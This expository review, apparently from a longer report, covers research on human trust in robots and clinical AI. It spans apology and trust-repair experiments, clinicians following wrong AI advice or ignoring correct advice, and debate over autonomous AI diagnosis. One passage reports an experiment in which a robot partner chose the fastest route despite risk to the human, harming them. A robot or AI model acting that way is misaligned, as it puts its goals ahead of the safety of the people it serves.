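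Repairs are also less effective after repeated errors. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. By the third mistake, none of the four usual repairs fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness. A robot that keeps making mistakes may deserve less trust whatever it says, though the researchers presented the result as a failure of repair.

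Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. People rated the robot higher when it acknowledged a failure than when it carried on without comment. This was true both when it named the error and fixed any misplaced piece, and when it apologized and said only that something might have gone wrong. The vaguer message prompted people to check the puzzle but gave them no information about how likely the next failure was.

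A robot that promises to improve is making a claim about its future performance. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. But Nesset, Romeo and colleagues found in *Robot Broken Promise?* that a robot that broke its promise lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure. A promise to improve is honest only if something about the robot has changed, for example if a faulty sensor has been repaired.

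*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence in an online experiment. Compensation worked best, and it increased trust and willingness to work with the robot again. But compensating for one error does not make the next less likely. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, and apologies worked better on people who were generally inclined to trust. Those people may also be the most likely to forgive a robot that is still unreliable.

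### What a sad face can repair

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* tested a more expressive apology. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted the bricks in storage. The robot displayed a happy face when it succeeded, and when it failed it displayed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance.

| Average trust (0–100) | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
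|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of lost trust recovered | 44% | 38% |

Every participant received the apology, so some of this recovery might have happened without it. Some parts of trust also recovered more than others. In the delivery task, ratings of the robot's warmth rose from the mid-60s to the high 70s after the apology, while its competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. The smaller rise in competence ratings makes sense, because a sad face is no evidence that the robot will deliver the next brick. Any rise in those ratings is harder to justify, since the robot had not yet performed any better.

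This experiment and the puzzle experiment used planned failures and did not compare a generally reliable robot with an unreliable one, so they can show that a message raised trust but not that it brought trust closer to the level justified by the robot's reliability. The experiments with driving programs and the drone are better evidence about calibration because they varied the machine's quality. The chatbot study also used planted faults, but its trustworthiness scores depended on the researchers' judgment.

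A fair test of apologies would compare a robot whose error was rare with one whose error was typical. If an apology raised trust in both equally, the small average effect in Esterwood and Robert's meta-analysis would be good for users of the second robot, because it would probably make the same kind of error again.

### Harm from an error and harm from a choice

People may also lose trust in a robot that worked as designed but put something else ahead of their safety. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied this in a simulated military mission in which a partner, either a robot or a virtual human, led the way and warned of danger. After the participant ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the hazard or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

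Participants rated the partner's ability, its concern for them (benevolence) and its integrity. All three ratings recovered when the partner explained that it had made an error, but only the ability rating recovered when it explained that it had made a choice. Results were similar for robots and virtual humans, but Kox reports 44 participants, so the study could easily have missed a difference between them.

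Kox and colleagues conclude that trust is harder to repair when the harm comes from a robot's choice than when it comes from a mistake. The lasting loss of trust may also be well calibrated. A robot that misses a threat might not do so again, but one programmed to put speed first will probably take the same risk on the next mission. The robot's explanation gives people a good reason to trust it less to choose a route, even if they still trust it to spot a threat.

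## When clinicians accept wrong AI advice

Most people in the robot experiments were students or volunteers with no training for the task. Clinicians have years of training and are accountable for their decisions, but they also follow wrong advice from AI. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary practice, because the most striking results come from experiments in which the AI was wrong unusually often.

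### False findings and missed findings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

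| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. That group had only five people, so its figures are the least certain.

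Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, so the table compares scores after correct advice with scores after wrong advice. These falls therefore don't measure the harm done by adding AI, because correct suggestions may have raised some scores while wrong ones lowered others. A radiologist who gave a wrong rating also may not have followed the suggestion, since they could have rejected it and picked a different wrong category.

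*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in the same 20 scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. In this study, then, the false findings mainly swayed inexperienced readers.

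Clinicians can also make mistakes when the AI marks nothing. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent with AI support.

This is an error of omission, like the missed failures in the 1993 flight-task experiment. Moray objected to calling those misses complacency, and his objection partly applies here. The mammogram readers' unaided scores at least show that they could have found many of the cancers they missed. But the test contained more AI errors than would occur in a screening clinic, and paying less attention to unmarked areas could still be sensible if the AI hardly ever missed a cancer.

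### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

In the randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained to use AI would still follow a chatbot's wrong advice. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

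Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. One group of 22 received the chatbot's recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

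The group given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group.

The average probably understates the harm in the cases with errors, because half of the second group's recommendations had not been altered. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the adjusted gap in those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the chatbot was also optional, and only about 70 percent of participants in both groups did so, according to the journal summary service NEJM Clinician.

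Both groups had access to AI, so the trial measures the harm done by the AI's errors, not the net effect of using AI. Physicians without a chatbot might have scored above or below 73.3 percent. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done worse. Still, the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not reliably prevent automation bias. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

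A physician can also independently reach the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but in some consultations the physician could not see them.

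In cases where the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched them 55.8 percent of the time when the suggestions were visible and 38.8 percent when they were hidden. Most of the agreement with wrong advice therefore seems to have come from physicians and the AI making the same mistakes independently, so the 55.8 percent figure alone would greatly overstate how often physicians deferred to the AI. The remaining 17 points may reflect the AI's influence, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

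Unlike Qazi and colleagues' trial, this experiment also compared physicians with and without the assistant. With it, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations, up from 62.3 percent without it, even though some of its suggestions were wrong. But the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the unassisted physicians look anything up, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

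People also defer to wrong advice when they believe it came from another person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received advice written by people but labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy under either label. In the simulated drone strikes, people changed their minds about as often when the advice came from a text box as when it came from a humanoid robot. Much of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice when unsure.

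### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In the diagnostic experiments, physicians saw no results that could have shown them the advice was bad. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians a chance to learn from results. They recruited physicians online and asked them to treat an invented disease with an unproven drug. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they had results from 223 physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other.

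Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact, the drug helped both groups equally in the first experiment and helped neither in the second.

At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct answer was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

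| | Experiment 1: "high sensitivity" | Experiment 1: "low sensitivity" | Experiment 2: "high sensitivity" | Experiment 2: "low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients the physicians treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rating by physicians | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

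The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, a typical physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, compared with about 3 of the others. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, leaving those ten extra patients untreated resulted in about five fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, the physicians gave a useless drug to most of the patients labeled as sensitive and rated it fairly effective.

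Following the labels also produced results that seemed to confirm them. Because physicians treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients in the first experiment, about 65 percent of those patients recovered, compared with about 48 percent of the others. Someone who compared only these overall rates would conclude that the AI was right. A physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other to see that it was wrong.

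To judge the drug itself, physicians also had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and in the first experiment a typical physician saw only about three untreated patients in the "high sensitivity" group. Physicians treated about half of the "low sensitivity" patients and rated the drug almost exactly right for that group. But seeing many untreated patients did not always lead to an accurate rating. In the second experiment, physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and still gave the useless drug a rating of 47.

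Part of the error may have little to do with AI. The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70 percent of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have reported how often treated patients got better and ignored how often untreated ones did. The same researchers had earlier found this pattern in members of the public, using labels they did not attribute to an AI. The labels caused the difference in ratings between the two groups of patients, but labels from a senior colleague might have had the same effect.

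Vinas and colleagues expected physicians who liked AI, or who thought this system was reliable, to follow the labels more closely. They measured these attitudes in the first experiment and found no such effect, so here too, people's stated attitudes were a poor guide to their behavior.

People in the picture-recognition experiment on trust could see at once when the aid was wrong, but in the drug experiments no single patient's outcome could show that the AI was wrong, because three in ten treated patients failed to recover whatever their label. The same problem is common in medicine, where a clinician who follows bad treatment advice may see a patient get worse without ever learning that the advice was to blame.

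The task was also artificial. The physicians had no medical history, test results or knowledge of the disease to check the labels against, and nobody told them whether the classification system had been validated. Physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so trusting the labels at first was reasonable. But they failed to revise their view as evidence came in.

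### Experience, confidence and time pressure

Researchers have long suspected that hurried or inexperienced clinicians rely more on machines. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

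The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

The AI's advice also misled some experts. A tissue sample needs at least 25 percent tumor cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers checked whether each estimate met that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or about 7 percent, an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side of the threshold switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell.

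The 7 percent is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The over-reliance rate, meaning the share of wrong advice that experts accepted, must be higher, so the 7 percent can't be compared with the results for mammograms.

Experts moved their estimates across the 25 percent line to agree with the AI 67 times, and only 29 of those moves were corrections. So although the AI's advice improved the average estimate, most of these moves took experts from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one. Chance probably explains some of this. Estimates of tumor cells vary a great deal, and an expert who says 27 percent one week may say 23 percent two weeks later without any advice. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens.

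The countdown did not make these harmful reversals more common; there were 19 with it and 19 without. The errors averaged 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but they varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant but modest increase.

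Time pressure does not always have this effect. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes earlier pathology research in which time pressure weakened "false confirmation", where an AI reinforces a pathologist's mistake by making the same one. In the simulated building evacuations, people in a hurry still avoided a robot that had led them astray. A ten-second timer also only partly reproduces the pressure in a hospital, which comes from a long list of cases.

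Experience had a more consistent effect. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands, from less than 5 years of experience to more than 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, which agrees with Lee and Moray's rule about self-confidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, also reports that experts and self-confident users are less likely to follow incorrect advice.

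But experience only partly protects clinicians. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were still 37 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Clinicians who rely less on AI also benefit less when it is correct. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, cites evidence that junior readers gain the most from correct AI and lose the most from incorrect AI. A hospital that kept AI away from its junior readers to protect them from its errors would also deny it to the people it could help most.

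Clinicians can't rely on feeling less certain when the AI is wrong. The pathology experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and the more confident they felt, the closer they stayed to its estimates. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis in 62.5 percent of cases when the AI was right and 40.0 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy.

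### What physicians wrote after real consultations

The main contrary evidence comes from working hospitals. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two medical centers in western China. Before seeing a specialist, patients in two of the three groups talked to a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The third group did not use the chatbot. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report.

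If physicians were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, their notes might look different from notes written without it. The researchers trained a program to tell apart 576 notes from consultations with a chatbot report and 300 from consultations without one. It did poorly, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.57, about what a coin toss would achieve if the test notes had the same mix. The researchers also found no significant differences between the two groups in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment.

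Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial had physicians read the report on the patient's phone specifically to stop them from pasting it into their notes. A hospital that put the same text into its record system, next to an "accept" button, might get a different result.

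The test also couldn't detect most automation bias. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis of asthma writes a note that looks like any other note about asthma. If the chatbot suggests roughly the same range of diagnoses as physicians do, it could mislead them about individual patients without changing the notes as a whole.

Comparing the chatbot's reports with physicians' notes doesn't show whether physicians deferred to the chatbot. The chatbot and the physician agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7 percent of cases. Across diagnoses, histories and tests, they disagreed in only 2.8 to 5.7 percent of cases, and in the rest the physician had written nothing to compare. So where a comparison was possible, they agreed more than 90 percent of the time. The chatbot may usually have been right, physicians may have deferred to it, or both. To tell which, researchers would need to know which reports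 were wrong and what the physician would have concluded alone.

The physicians said the reports affected their thinking. Of the 111, 72 found the chatbot useful for making decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

Physicians' accounts of how they handle wrong AI advice offer only limited reassurance. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that the physician remains responsible for the decision, and one said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." But three participants recalled cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by an AI's answer. People can report only the errors they noticed, so interviews will tend to miss the cases in which automation bias did the most harm.

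### From planted errors to ordinary practice

The simulated AI in the mammogram experiment was wrong in 30 percent of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use. Across all 40 cases, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 percent of mammograms correctly, less than the 70 percent they would have reached by accepting every suggestion. If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5 percent of the time, they would rate about 77 percent correctly.

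Clinicians might behave differently with a system that rarely fails, however. Research on complacency suggests that people check such machines less, so clinicians could catch a smaller share of the errors. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overestimate how many patients wrong advice affects and underestimate how readily clinicians accept it.

Large trials avoid this problem because they measure outcomes at a system's natural error rate. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it. Cancers that came to light between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). Some radiologists may well have missed cancers because the AI did not flag them, but the AI helped them find more cancers than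 they missed this way. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The low stakes of these experiments are harder to allow for. A physician who misdiagnoses a written case harms nobody. Physicians might check advice more carefully when treating a real patient, as people in the driving simulator intervened more when they expected a shock for crashing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But interruptions and fatigue in real clinics leave less attention for checking. Physicians in an experiment may also assume that researchers would not give them bad advice, just as volunteers in the staged fire may have assumed that a university would not endanger them.

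Vignettes are also limited because all the relevant facts are on the page, and the physician can't examine the patient again or order a test to settle a disagreement with the AI. In practice, blood results may soon reveal that a suggestion was wrong. But a physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis early may never order the test that would have exposed it.

The models are also out of date. Qazi and colleagues used GPT-4o, which has since been replaced by much more capable models. Better models should give wrong advice less often, but, as with partly automated cars, this reduces harm only if users don't become correspondingly less careful.

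Some evidence suggests that physicians can still tell good answers from bad ones with a somewhat newer model. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked answers from a system built on OpenAI's o3, which used tools and showed its reasoning. They ranked its answer first in 23.9 percent of cases where it was wrong, and failed to rank it first in only 4.6 percent of cases where it was right. But ranking answers side by side invites comparison, while a clinician who sees a single recommendation has to think of the alternatives unaided.

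## When clinicians reject or ignore correct AI advice

Clinicians also dismiss correct advice from machines. The oldest examples involve alerts in hospital software. Prescribing systems warn doctors about drug interactions and risky doses, and other programs alert staff when a patient seems to be deteriorating.

### Alert fatigue

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports that frequent alerts, many of them false, can cause *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians trust alerts less and start ignoring them. Clinicians override many medication warnings, and researchers have linked this to a higher risk of prescribing errors and harm to patients. The overrides may not have caused the harm, since patients who take many drugs trigger more warnings and also face more risks.

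A hospital can't tell from the override rate alone whether clinicians trust alerts too little. Suppose a doctor sees 100 warnings, of which 20 are useful, and overrides all 80 useless ones and 5 useful ones. About 94 percent of those 85 overrides are justified, yet the doctor has ignored a quarter of the useful warnings. To find this out, the hospital would need reviewers to check each override against the patient's record.

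The doctor in this example has to read five warnings to find one that matters. If the useful and useless ones look alike, the doctor may get into the habit of dismissing them and close a useful warning before reading it.

The same problem affects alerts about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that tracked how often staff acted on alerts, whether they started the treatment protocol, and how many patients died, adjusted for risk. Counting only responses to alerts would be misleading, because a nurse who ignores an alert may already have started treatment.

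### Small gains from a good adviser

Clinicians can also gain little from advice they have asked for. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use conventional resources such as medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. The researchers scored the physicians' diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and their proposed next steps.

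The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, but it could plausibly range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92 percent, an adjusted 16 points above the group without GPT-4. That lead is uncertain, with a range of 2 to 30 points, because it comes from only three runs through six cases.

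People still often cite the GPT-4 trial as evidence that physicians ignore good advice, although the model is now several generations old. Physicians may have seen correct diagnoses and rejected them, but we can't tell from the scores how often they did.

Goh and colleagues suggest poor prompting as another possible cause. They refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the whole case, but they gave the physicians no such prompt. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot at most once. A physician who asks a narrow question about one symptom may never see the diagnosis GPT-4 would have reached from the full case.

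The physicians also had only about nine minutes per case. The scoring gave credit for listing evidence, so a physician who reached the right diagnosis but typed a brief justification lost points. Because a chatbot can write a full list in seconds, some of its lead may reflect more complete answers rather than better diagnoses.

### The same accuracy from a dipstick and an AI

In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) separated distrust from prompting by giving physicians a result they did not have to ask for. In the study, 372 Danish primary care physicians read six vignettes about patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result and answered again.

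Some physicians received a result from a urine dipstick, a familiar test, while others received one from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history and the dipstick result. The researchers specified that both the dipstick and the tool would detect 80 percent of infections and correctly clear 60 percent of uninfected patients, so the physicians should have given both results equal weight.

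Bayes' rule gives that weight. A positive result is twice as likely in an infected patient (80 percent) as in an uninfected one (40 percent), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely in an infected patient (20 percent against 60), so it cuts the odds to a third of what they were. The table starts with a physician who puts the chance of infection at 50 percent and applies the weights that Huang and colleagues estimated.

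| | Bayes' rule | After the dipstick | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly but gave too little weight to the AI, especially when its result was negative. Across all vignettes, they changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result and about 11 after an AI result.

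Much of the gap came from physicians who ignored the AI. About 34 percent of those shown AI results changed their estimate by less than three points in most vignettes, compared with 7 percent of those shown dipstick results. The physicians who ignored the AI were more likely to say that they distrusted it or could not see how it worked. They were similar to other physicians in age, sex and quality of prescribing, but their clinics used technology such as video consultations less.

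Physicians who did use the AI gave its positive results as much weight as positive dipstick results, but underweighted its negative ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training, because doctors learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection and have no such rule for a new tool. The mistake affected treatment, as physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

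Ignoring the AI may have been more reasonable than these figures suggest. The physicians already knew the dipstick's accuracy from experience, and their estimates of it were close to the stated figures. They had only the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy. It is cautious to discount an unfamiliar tool until someone has tested it locally, although the researchers had asked the physicians to assume that the AI was clinically approved.

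### Counting the same evidence twice

The Danish physicians also made an error that distrust can't explain. In a second set of vignettes, they saw both an AI result and a dipstick result. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result should have added nothing. These physicians changed their estimates as much as those who believed the two results were independent. In comparable cases, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result almost doubled the antibiotic prescribing rate.

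Huang and colleagues report that this matches a central finding of a 2023 radiology experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same X-ray may both mistake the same shadow for disease, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. Suppose the shadow triples the odds of disease. A radiologist who starts at a 50 percent probability of disease should end at 75 percent, but one who counts the shadow again when the AI flags it will reach 90 percent. Agarwal's team also found that AI predictions that were neither clearly positive nor clearly negative could make radiologists' decisions worse.

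A physician who ignores a good tool may need evidence that it works. A physician who counts the same evidence twice, once directly and once through the tool's advice, needs to know what information the tool used. Trusting the tool more could make this error worse.

### Advice that needs no prompting

The assistant in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations in Spain also needed no prompts, because it listened to the conversation and displayed its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was correct and physicians could see it, they gave it as their first diagnosis in 73 of 89 consultations (82 percent). When it was correct but hidden, they reached the same diagnosis on their own in 47 of 73 (64 percent).

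When the assistant's leading suggestion was correct, physicians therefore failed to rank it first 18 percent of the time, although some may have listed it second or third. They matched 56 percent of its wrong suggestions, so in this experiment they were better at using good advice than at resisting bad advice. The assistant also lengthened consultations by an average of 35 seconds, or about 11 percent.

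Physicians with the assistant did about as well as the assistant alone, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference either way. The benefit seemed to come from the harder half of the cases. Accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter and 31 in the next hardest, barely changed in the third, and fell by 8 in the easiest. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers ranked the cases by how well unassisted physicians did on them. A case that those physicians happened to get wrong counted as hard and left more room for the assisted group to look better.

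Other evidence suggests that labeling advice as AI-generated does not by itself make physicians less willing to accept it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, who rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a specialist had written them.

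This is consistent with the Danish result because the comparisons were different. Physicians can judge written advice by its reasoning, whoever wrote it, but they can judge a bare positive or negative result only by the tool's reputation. The Danish physicians also compared the AI with a test they had used for years, not with a colleague. However, equal adoption rates do not show that physicians' trust is well calibrated, since they could be equally bad at spotting errors from both sources.

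### Overtrust and undertrust in the same workforce

Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 57 measured trust. Some studies reported that clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, and others that they dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use AI at all. In some, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the AI was performing as well as expected. The review can't show which problem is more common, because only 17 of the 57 studies observed behavior and 6 measured calibration.

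*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a small experiment that found both problems in one group of 59 nurses and 9 physicians, recruited through an online panel. Each participant judged AI recommendations for 21 vignettes and learned after each judgment whether the recommendation had been correct. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong.

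The participants accepted 50 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16 percent of the correct ones. The 16 percent includes 50 missing answers counted as rejections, and without them the rate is 13 percent. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale.

Some rejections of correct advice were reasonable because the AI was wrong more than half the time. Participants judged about 66 percent of the recommendations correctly, compared with 48 percent if they had accepted them all and 52 percent if they had rejected them all. These rates may not apply to hospital staff, because the researchers did not check participants' professional credentials and used fictional cases drafted by GPT-4.

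Records from practice cover more cases but are harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see a list of diagnoses from an AI. They chose its top suggestion in 61 percent of visits and a different diagnosis from the list in 23 percent. In the remaining 16 percent they chose a diagnosis that was not on the list, but without an independent diagnosis nobody can tell how often that was a mistake.

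Rejections of AI advice can look worse than they are, even when researchers know the right answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 assessments of ear images. They accepted the AI's answer 395 times and were then right 96 percent of the time. They rejected it 104 times and were right in 33 cases (32 percent).

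But clinicians probably rejected the AI mostly on difficult images, where it was also more likely to be wrong. It was wrong in the 33 cases where a clinician rejected its answer and was right. In the other 71 rejections, either the AI was right or both it and the clinician were wrong. The rejections lowered overall accuracy only if the AI was right in more than 33 of those 71. Otology professors accepted the AI's answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for junior residents and 84 percent for senior residents.

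### Why undertrust costs more as AI improves

As in the earlier 100-case example, a clinician improves on an AI only by rejecting more wrong recommendations than correct ones, and a more accurate AI gives fewer wrong recommendations to reject. The table applies the same error rates (10 percent of correct advice rejected, 60 percent of wrong advice accepted) to a clinician working with AIs of different accuracy.

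| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the clinician with the AI | Effect of the clinician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 87.5% | −7.5 points |
| 99% | 89.5% | −9.5 points |

To match an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, this clinician could reject only about 1 in 250 correct recommendations. With the error rates from Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, clinician review stops improving accuracy once the AI is right more than about 75 percent of the time.

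These rates would probably change with the AI's accuracy. Clinicians who rarely see it fail may reject less of its advice, which would reduce the loss but also let more errors through. The table also treats all errors as equally harmful. With a 95 percent accurate AI, this clinician's review is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does about five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. With a 99 percent accurate AI, the harm has to be about 25 times as great, so review makes most sense where a rare error could kill the patient.

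### Whether AI should decide some cases alone

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla took this reasoning further in a *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They expect that in some areas, such as diagnosis and the choice of tests, AI working alone will give better care than doctors who use AI, and they think it could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They reject the physician Robert Wachter's view that doctors aided by AI will give the best care and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

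*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) relies mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. It reports that people and AI did better together when people were the better judges, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone. The essay attributes the worse results partly to algorithm aversion, which it describes as strongest among highly trained experts.

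This is compatible with the many studies in which AI helps clinicians. Strong and colleagues found positive results in 76 of 87 comparisons between clinicians with AI and clinicians without it. Those comparisons show that AI can help clinicians do better, but they don't measure whether the AI alone would have done better still.

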